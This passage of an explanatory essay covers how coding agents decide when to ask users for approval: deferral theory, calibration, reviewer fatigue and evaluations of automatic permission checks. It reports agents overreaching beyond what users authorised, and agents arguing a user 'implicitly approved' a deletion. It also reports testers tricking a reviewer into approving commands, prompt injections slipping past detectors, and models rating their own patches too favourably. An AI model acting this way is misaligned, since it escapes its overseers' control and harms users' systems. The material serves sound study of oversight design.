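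But nothing in the model's design keeps the share for deferring below one half, and above one half the formula gives an expert accuracy of more than 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 100% for 39.4% of 10,000 test images. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. Capping the estimates at 100% still left a calibration error of 7.6%.

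A model with bad estimates can still defer in the right cases, because it only has to rank deferring above its other options. The accuracy of the estimates matters once questions carry a penalty, because the rule q − p > c_l/c_w depends on the size of the gap between q and p. If the model estimates the developer's accuracy at 100% when it is actually 60%, it will ask about the build tool even though acting would have a lower expected penalty.

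Verma and Nalisnick's fix, the one-vs-all method, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each possible answer and another to predict whether the person will be right. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns each classifier's raw output, g, into a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The extra classifier learns from both the person's mistakes and their successes. The method reduced the calibration error to 3.0% without making the system less accurate.

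The probabilities of the different answers no longer have to add up to 100%, and the method may do worse when data are scarce or when one category is very rare, as harmful commands are. The experts in these tests were simulated. Mou and colleagues point out that most work on learning to defer assumes that the person's reliability never changes.

### What miscalibration costs

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* puts a limit on the cost of bad estimates when a weaker model can hand a task to a stronger one. Let B be the weaker model's true chance of success, given the signals so far, and B̂ its estimate. If a wrong answer costs L, using B̂ instead of B adds at most this much to the expected cost:

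L × average of |B − B̂|

An earlier example reaches this limit exactly. When each mistake cost $40, the agent that overstated its chances by 10 percentage points cost an average of $4 (10% of $40) more than asking a question would have.

The limit applies only at the threshold where acting and handing over lead to the same loss. At a badly chosen threshold, a tiny error in the estimate can cause a large loss. In the paper's example, the true chance is 49%, the estimate is 51% and the threshold is 50%. With L at 1, the limit would be 0.02, but the actual loss is 0.26.

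The calculation also treats the stronger model's accuracy as constant, which the paper's own test contradicts. On 257 short programming tasks, the stronger model solved 81% overall but only 56% of the ones the weaker model had failed. A threshold based on the 81% would overstate the value of handing over the tasks that most need help. The paper's results on the best threshold and on how much labelled data it takes also assume that the signals at successive steps are independent once the outcome is fixed, which the paper acknowledges is false for real text.

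A low calibration error doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for individual tasks. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, and always reports 50%. Its calibration error is zero, but every estimate is off by 45 percentage points. The paper recommends the Brier score, which does reveal the problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). This agent scores 0.25, while one that reported the true chance for each task would score 0.0475.

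Confident mistakes do the most damage. In the paper's simulation, the model could not tell some failures from successes. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the model handed over fewer tasks for help (37% instead of 47%).

### When the guarantees fail

#### New cases differ from the calibration sample

A new model, an unfamiliar project or riskier work can make the calibration sample out of date. According to Rahman and colleagues, if the guaranteed limit is α, the rate on new cases is at most α + TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With a distance of 10%, a limit of 2% becomes 12%. A company rarely knows this distance, so the formula is little help in practice.

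Old thresholds can still work when their guarantee no longer applies. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, separate thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% limit in all eight trials with new models or attacks, which is encouraging.

Recalibrating after each model update restores the guarantee. Labelling ordinary cases is fairly quick. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours for 400 one-step examples. Harmful cases are again the main obstacle. A company could keep a library of dangerous commands and rerun its check on them after every update, but the library would reflect the old agent's mistakes, and the new agent may make different ones.

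Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as results come in, so they don't need a fixed sample. One such method, from Kiyani and colleagues, has the agent sometimes ask at random. For any sequence of cases, it limits the miss rate, which is the share of useful questions the agent has failed to ask so far. However, this limit is loose until there have been very many cases. If the agent asks at random 5% of the time, then after 10,000 cases in which help would have been useful, the formula still allows a miss rate nearly 30 percentage points above the target. After 100,000, it allows about 9 points. In the experiments the miss rate settled at the target, so the formula is pessimistic. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole history, so the miss rate can still be high in a particular week.

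#### Steps in one session depend on each other

Each action an agent takes changes what it sees next, so a calibration guarantee for separate cases doesn't apply to the steps of one job.

KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole sequences. It scores each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any of the right steps, so that the guarantee covers the complete plan. Each calibration example must include the right action at every step, and labelling 400 of them took about four hours. The robot also has to ask for help more often. When it sorted food, it asked at least once in 92% of trials, even though the target allowed a quarter of them to fail.

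Dependence between cases also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a company tests a check on 300 harmful commands from 30 sessions and finds no misses. If commands within a session are nearly alike, the test provides only about as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Rahman and colleagues recommend keeping one case per session, or counting a session as a failure if any case in it fails.

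#### An average hides a dangerous group

An overall error limit α allows errors to concentrate in one rare kind of action. A group that makes up a share p of all cases can have an error rate as high as α/p. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 12% of fields determined the target of an action, so a 1% limit on all fields allowed an error rate of about 8% in these fields, which determined where money went. If database commands were 2% of a coding agent's actions, a 1% overall limit would allow half of them to be wrong.

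In one of their tests, the measured rate was 2.9%, well under the overall limit of 10%, but every attacked target field got through.

Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this, but agents then complete fewer tasks. In replays of recorded runs, they completed about 35% of tasks with no defence, 27% with an overall limit and 10% with a limit for each role. Completion with role limits rose to 25% when the system could restore a trusted value instead of blocking the field. Each group also needs its own sample, so certifying a miss rate below 1% for ten kinds of command takes 2,990 harmful examples. Pooling rare groups reduces the data needed, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, and a rare group within it can still have a high miss rate.

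#### Attackers choose the cases

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Attackers look for wording that gets past the check, so their inputs won't resemble a random sample of past inputs.

Rahman and colleagues' detector relied heavily on spotting the attacker's exact words. When they removed those words from the readable text, its discrimination fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. With a threshold set on the old attacks, bad values then got through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, exceeding the 2% limit. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. The system would need recalibrating again as soon as attackers changed their approach.

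#### A weak score keeps its guarantee by asking constantly

KnowNo had a similar problem with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. The system still chose the right plan in 87% of situations, above its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

Kiyani and colleagues found that a model's raw confidence did not reliably indicate when help would be useful. On some tasks, having the model ask for help whenever its raw confidence fell below a threshold led to more questions than letting it decide when to ask, at the same rate of missed help. Scores updated using the results of earlier questions did better on nearly every task.

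The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had the same weakness. If an agent completes 35% of its tasks and its confidence doesn't help predict which ones, the only way to guarantee a 5% error rate is to send every task to the user. The user would again have to review everything, and the guarantee would depend on how carefully they did it.

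## What if the person the agent asks is tired?

People review better at some times of day than others. Mou and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings by 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

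The usual deferral rule treats the person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, so an agent that follows it asks as readily at the end of a long session as at the start.

### A threshold for an inattentive reviewer

Someone who answers a permission prompt can only approve or block an action. Let h be the person's catch rate, and suppose for simplicity that they never block a good action. As before, p is the agent's chance of being right, c_l is the cost of a question and c_w is the cost of a mistake. Then

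cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w

cost of asking = c_l + (1 − p) × (1 − h) × c_w

Asking is cheaper when

1 − p > c_l / (h × c_w)

This is the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, solved for the chance of error. If the person catches everything, h is 1 and the formula gives Chow's threshold. The table shows how likely an error must be before a $2 question pays:

| Catch rate | Mistake costs $40 | Mistake costs $50,000 |
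|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 1 in 22,500 |
| 17% | 29% | 1 in 4,250 |
| 5% | 100% | 1 in 1,250 |

The last two rows use the catch rates of Anthropic's paid testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. The person's lapses hardly matter at a 90% catch rate, but at 5%, asking about a $40 mistake only breaks even when the agent is certain to be wrong, so it is never worth asking.

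A question about the production database is still worth asking when the risk is quite low, but a tired person's answer gives little protection. If a command has a one in ten chance of doing $50,000 of damage, asking someone who catches 5% of bad commands reduces the expected damage from $5,000 to $4,750. The agent should neither run such a command without asking nor rely on a tired person's approval. It could look for a reversible way to do the job, or leave the command until someone can study it properly.

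Questions may also do harm beyond the time they take. Suppose repetition caused the testers' catch rate to fall from 17% to 5% over about 50 prompts, which the experiment can't establish. Each prompt would then have lowered it by about 0.24 percentage points. If the rest of a session carries $1,000 of expected harm, one more prompt lets through another $2.40 of it. That is more than the $2 of the user's time the prompt takes, even if the prompt was about a harmless test run.

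### Six more catches

A tired person adds even less when an automatic check has already reviewed the action. In the planted-command experiment, Anthropic's check caught 937 of 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize. So for a person who reviews what a check has let through, h in the threshold above is only about 5%.

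Those six catches would be expensive in ordinary work. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the 1,053 harmful commands would be spread among about a million actions. Spending five seconds reading each request would take a person nearly 1,500 hours, or $146,000 at $100 an hour. If there were no automatic check, that person would catch 143 harmful commands, at about $1,000 each. Adding the same review to an automatic check would catch six more than the check alone, at about $24,000 each.

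Letting a person overrule the check may do more harm than good. If testers had made the final decision on every block, and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have upheld only 137 of the 937 blocks.

They might have answered differently, though, because a question that follows a block is much more likely to concern real danger. Suppose the check catches 89% of harmful actions and blocks an illustrative 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, it would refer 89 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones to the user. About 8% of the questions would then concern harmful actions, compared with 0.1% if the user reviewed everything. People are better at finding targets in visual searches when targets are more common, and the browser-game players who expected attacks caught most of them. With about 1,100 questions instead of 100,000, users would also have less opportunity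 to become habituated.

Marking a question as important may not be enough to make people review it carefully. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. In Yan's simulated day, people who saw fewer prompts approved just as many unrequested actions. A direct test would be to show some users a planted command in an ordinary prompt, and show others the same command in a rare warning that explains the danger.

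Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer which actions the user can reverse. They would also let users reject a whole approach, which should spare them a series of questions about variations on it. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An agent that learns when to ask from a user's past answers will take a tired user's clicks as a sign that the user doesn't want to be asked.

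### Planning around fatigue

An agent could instead save its questions for when the person is most likely to answer them well. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a system called FALCON that does this for classification tasks. It assumes that a person's accuracy, w, depends on how many cases they have decided so far, ρ. During a short warm-up, accuracy rises from w₀ to a peak:

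w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ/ρ_peak)²

After that it declines towards a floor, slowly at first and then steeply:

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k × (ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here ρ_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, ρ_mid is the middle of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after 10 cases. Accuracy is 98% after 50 cases but drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

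Ordinary learning to defer can treat every case separately. But if people tire, giving them a case now makes them less accurate on later ones, so the system has to plan ahead. FALCON therefore bases each decision on the person's workload as well as the case. Only cases that go to the person add to the workload. FALCON learns by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions and earning a reward for each right answer, whether from the person or the AI.

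The designers also set lower and upper limits on the share of cases the person gets. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside these limits. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, leave the AI to decide about 40% of cases.

The table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier methods at sorting photographs into 100 categories. The figures are average accuracies over every possible split of the work between person and AI, and neither method had trained on the particular pattern of fatigue:

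| Simulated person | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Tires normally | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.5% | 71.7% |

FALCON led by 2.4 percentage points even when the person hardly tired, so part of its advantage probably comes from something other than tracking fatigue. In the main tests, which mixed many fatigue patterns, it led by 3 points on these photographs and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image sets.

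None of these tests involved real people making decisions. The closest was a simulation based on a study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the simulated person made random errors on a different task, classifying images of colon tissue. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the session ends. Neither assumption fits a developer who takes a coffee break or spends two hours debugging between prompts.

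### Inferring accuracy from recent answers

Mou and colleagues drop the fixed fatigue curve and use a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. With each case, the network also receives whether the person was right on the most recent handed-over case with a known result.

In their main test, the simulated person's accuracy followed the record of one of three real image labellers. The table gives the accuracy of person and model together:

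| System | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores changes over time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Gets results immediately | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Gets results every 10 cases | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Never gets results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The system kept nearly all of its advantage without results. It had learned in training when each labeller usually got worse, so recent answers added little information. Results helped more when a labeller departed from the usual pattern. If accuracy dropped by 15 points for five cases, results added 0.2 to 0.6 points during the drop. Results still helped when some were wrong or missing. For the first labeller, their contribution fell from 0.36 points to 0.27 when 30% were wrong, and to 0.25 when three quarters were missing.

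This makes the method less adaptive than it sounds. When sessions ran longer than those in training and the third labeller was 10 points less accurate than expected, the method did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time.

When the researchers replayed the labellers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. Real answers are better evidence than those of a wholly simulated person, though each labeller had only 200. In a test on chest X-rays, the score for telling images with a given finding from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The simulated radiologist's accuracy followed a published study of fatigue, but the researchers exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart.

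#### What would have to be shown for coding

In these tests, the AI takes over when the person gets tired. A coding agent can't take over the review of its own command like this, because the user was supposed to check the agent's judgment that the command is fine. Unless a separate check is available, running the command without asking a tired user means running it unreviewed.

A developer's recent answers are also much less informative than an image labeller's. A company can measure a developer's catch rate only with harmful commands, which are rare, so it would have to plant many for each person. Even ten misses in a row are only about four times as likely from a developer who catches 5% of harmful commands as from one who catches 17%.

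It would probably be easier to learn how attention changes for developers in general, for example with the number of prompts already answered or the time of day. Researchers would have to plant commands at random points over whole working days, in projects the developers care about, and measure how quickly attention recovers after a break. A fatigue-aware agent would then have to let through less harm than a simple limit on prompts per hour, without delaying more work. Mou and colleagues point out that an employer could use such records of developers' attention to monitor individual workers.

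### When questions have to wait

Even a well-rested developer who runs several agents can have five questions waiting at once. An agent with a fixed threshold for asking will ask just as readily when the developer is behind as when the developer has time to spare.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social networks. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. In the paper's model, each post waits in a queue and can do harm for as long as it stays visible. The system sends a post for review only if the estimated loss from leaving the decision to the AI is larger than the delay the post would cause the others, which the system judges by how many posts of the same type are already waiting.

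The loss from leaving a post to the AI depends on how much the harm varies among posts of that type, as well as on the average harm. If nearly all posts of one type are mildly harmful, a reviewer will rarely change the decision. A type that is harmless on average but occasionally terrible may deserve more of the reviewers' time. Similarly, it may be more useful for a coding agent to ask about a delete command that is usually harmless than about an edit that is often slightly wrong.

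Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. In their rule, the cost of a question includes the waiting it causes. Suppose that a developer takes two minutes per question, that each minute of waiting costs $1, and that the developer's time costs $2 as before. Joining an empty queue then costs $4 in all, and joining behind four other questions costs $12. If a mistake costs $40, the agent should ask at a 10% chance of error when nobody is waiting, but only at 30% when four questions are. (These invented figures leave out the delay to questions that arrive later, which would raise the thresholds further.)

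The system has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence from the experts' feedback. The experts supply the right answer only for questions the system passes on, and only once they reach them. If a few lucky early answers made the model look accurate, the system would stop passing questions on and might never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system passes on more questions while it has little data. Over 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential when they were slower.

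In both models, reviewers are always right, however long the queue. A developer with five agents waiting may well start approving things to clear the backlog. A long queue would then lower the catch rate as well as make each question more burdensome, and the threshold for asking should rise for both reasons.

### Where to put the questions in a task

An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking about several steps at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. When they found a mistake, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning, told the agent which one was wrong, and waited for it to redo the rest.

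The researchers used this pattern to schedule checks. Checking later can mean fewer checks, but it leaves more steps to search and redo if something has gone wrong. For each possible gap between checks, their method adds the time the user needs to confirm the work to the expected time to find and fix the first mistake. It works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from every point in the task. In an example with five steps, the second step succeeds 70% of the time and the last three succeed 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

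Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules on 48 people, using simulated tasks in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules shortened the average task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the steps since the previous one. This is a reason to expect better answers to questions about short stretches of work, provided people check properly and don't just finish sooner.

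Coding agents in Manual mode have the opposite problem of too many checks, and the study didn't compare a schedule with approving every action. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. The method assumes that a check always finds any mistake. It also counts only time, although a user who can redo a bad image edit may not be able to restore a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

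Participants' preferences were a poor guide to where checks were needed. They trusted agents more on tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, and wanted fewer checks on them, even though agents often failed at that task.

### Would help change the outcome?

All these methods try to ask when the agent is likely to be wrong. But a high risk of failure doesn't justify a question if the person can't do anything about it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe two points in an agent's work that both have an 82% risk of failure. At one, a more capable helper could still rescue the task, but at the other the agent has already ruined it and the best choice is to quit. A rule based only on risk has to treat both points the same way.

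What matters is the value of intervening:

value of intervention = expected result with help − expected result without it

Ordinary logs can't show this because they record only what followed the agent's actual choice. The researchers therefore replayed recorded tasks up to a chosen point and confirmed that every step matched the original. From there they ran each option separately: letting the agent continue, bringing in the helper, or quitting. They used the results to train a controller that chooses an option based only on the work so far, without having to try the alternatives once it is in use.

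They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that agents carry out through text. The main measure was regret, the average gap between the scores of the best option and the option the controller chose. A success earned about 1 point, a failure lost about 1, and quitting scored 0. A controller trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51. The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor, with the same inputs and type of decision rule, to predict how well the task would go if the helper took over, and regret fell to 0.09.

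Rescaling the agent's confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, bringing in the helper was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, and no rescaling can separate those two groups.

The helper in these comparisons was a scripted expert. For a more realistic test, the researchers ran 300 new tasks in which a small model could hand over to GPT-5.4. They compared a rule based on predicted failure with a fuller controller trained on the results of each option:

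| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the option with the best predicted result | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

Fewer requests for help led to more successes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants fewer prompts. But the gain was largest in ALFWorld, much smaller in simulated science experiments, and smaller still on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the only "help" was the same model checking its own answer. When the scripted expert could take only two or three steps, predicting the result with help was no longer enough for the controller to beat the failure-based rule. It also had to predict the result without help.

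Neither helper was a person, but the distinction applies directly to permission prompts. Suppose that two commands each have a 10% chance of causing $40 of damage. One openly erases files, and the other, `npm run analyze`, hides its effect in a script. Players of the browser game blocked 88% of blatantly destructive commands but only 35% of the `npm run analyze` requests. At those catch rates, a question that costs $2 is worth asking if the risk is above 5.7% for the first command or above 14% for the second. The agent should therefore ask about the first. For the second, it would do better to show what the script does, which might raise the catch rate enough to make the question worthwhile.

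A company could measure the value of asking the developer by replaying coding sessions in disposable copies of a project, although commands that contact outside servers would be hard to repeat. Repeating the developer's judgment is even harder, because someone who has already judged a command can't see it for the first time again. The company would need different developers to judge the same command, some at the start of a session and some after their fiftieth prompt.

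## How well do automatic approval checks work in use?

Vendors have mostly dealt with inattentive users by no longer asking them for routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a model to approve or block risky actions. Auto mode, the better documented of the two, blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's tester experiment, but other tests have given quite different results.

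### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first lets through edits inside the project, actions that match the user's saved rules, and tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. Everything else goes to the check, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and jobs that the agent delegates to other agents.

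Auto mode ignores broad saved rules, such as one covering every Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as one for a code formatter.

The check has a fast stage and a slow stage. In the fast stage, a model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the fast stage, so few need the slow one.

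A block doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason, with instructions to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run, it stops.

Users can still require a prompt for particular commands. However, Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested already asked about too few of the gaps in their instructions, so auto mode may lead agents to skip some useful questions.

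### Why the check doesn't read the agent's explanations

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic excluded the commentary so that an agent's claims, such as that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, wouldn't influence the check. Prompt injections enter through tool output, such as the text of a web page, so excluding it keeps an attacker's instructions away from the check. A separate scanner looks for injections in that output and warns the agent.

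Anthropic also tried giving the check other inputs. Including the commentary and tool output made it worse at catching overreaching actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest overreaching ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Leaving out tool output makes some actions harder to check. If the agent cancels a job, "abc123", that the user never mentioned, the check can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

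Using a separate check also avoids the bias models show when they judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate whether the patches were correct. When a model rated its patch in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message, discrimination between correct and incorrect patches was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response, mostly because the model rated incorrect patches higher. In one test with insecure code, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve the code.

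The bias depended mainly on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Moving the patch to a new conversation helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. Auto mode sends its material to a separate classifier, so it should avoid most of this bias.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were simple. A discrimination of 0.99 is also far above the near-chance results in Kaddour's tests, so it is weak evidence of how well models can review harder work. The drop still matters for anyone testing a check. Khullar and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when models rated another model's code, so a company that tests its check on a fixed set of other models' actions could miss it.

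### The error rates from March

Anthropic published these results when it introduced auto mode in March 2026:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real agents that went too far while trying to help. It is based on nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%.

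Even that range holds only if the 52 actions are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out anything that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast stage and to compare possible inputs for the check. The check may therefore do worse on new cases.

More than half of the misses were actions that the fast stage had flagged and the slow stage then allowed. But the slow stage also reduced needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, there are about 810 fewer needless blocks for each additional overreaching action that gets through. This is a good trade for most work, since the agent usually recovers from a block by itself, but it may be a bad one when a single mistake could destroy a production database.

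In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the check treats this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The check may also treat a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

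A model that is better at spotting dangerous commands wouldn't necessarily fix this. The check also has to work out what the user would allow, which the user may never have stated.

### Fewer harmful sessions, or different ones?

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode also led to less harm in real use. The company had a model review sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used auto mode and 6.3% of those that used manual approval.

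These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

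Users also chose their mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual review for such changes. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual review worked better. The comparison is some evidence for auto mode, but much weaker evidence than a trial that assigned users to a mode at random would provide.

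Gusto's own figures are also hard to interpret. About 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one needless block, so false alarms alone could account for the figure.

Outside testing gives better evidence that the check has improved. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

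That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making its changes. On a set Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Neither figure can replace the 17%, because Apollo's attacks are deliberate, unlike the overreach of an agent trying to help.

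### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on March 24 as a preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments, and its engineers acknowledged that it was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. By July 10, it was available to all users.

On August 14, the check became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By then, Anthropic was comparing it with an average user who clicks through prompts. That comparison is reasonable for choosing a default for everyone, but careful reviewers can't use it to decide whether to switch.

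On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By November 23, it was the default on every Claude Code plan (Ganglani, 2026, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*). According to Anthropic's documentation, one exception is organizations with special settings for US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode.

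### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

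Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's check. It can read the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only commands to investigate. This helps it see what a command would affect, but also makes it easier to influence through a misleading explanation or hostile web page. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer considers it again and may still refuse.

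OpenAI published these results in April:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests approved, from real internal use | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overreaching actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied, in three main categories | 99.3% |

The approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved. If some users approved without looking, a few of the reviewer's denials could have been correct. The safety tests used synthetic cases, and OpenAI doesn't report how many, so nobody can calculate confidence intervals. The 90.3% also isn't comparable with auto mode's 83% catch rate on real overreach, because synthetic cases may be easier.

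Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied, and that the reviewer can't stop harm inside the sandbox.

### What outside researchers found

The best independent comparison is much less favourable to both products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and a similar agent, Qwen Code, on 128 jobs such as cancelling tasks and deleting old branches. The jobs came from an earlier stress test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the requests are deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

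Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the answer key, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. The checks also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

Much of this isn't the checks' fault. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them appeared nowhere in the request or the tool output. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

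| Check | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Stating the limits also helped the three agents, none of which proposed a forbidden action when they repeated all 128 jobs with the added sentence.

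Still, the original results are a problem for Anthropic, which instructs the check to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized. Its examples of actions to block include deleting a batch of branches after a vague request to clean up, and cancelling a job the user hadn't clearly identified. The benchmark contains both kinds of task, and the check often let the agent go ahead.

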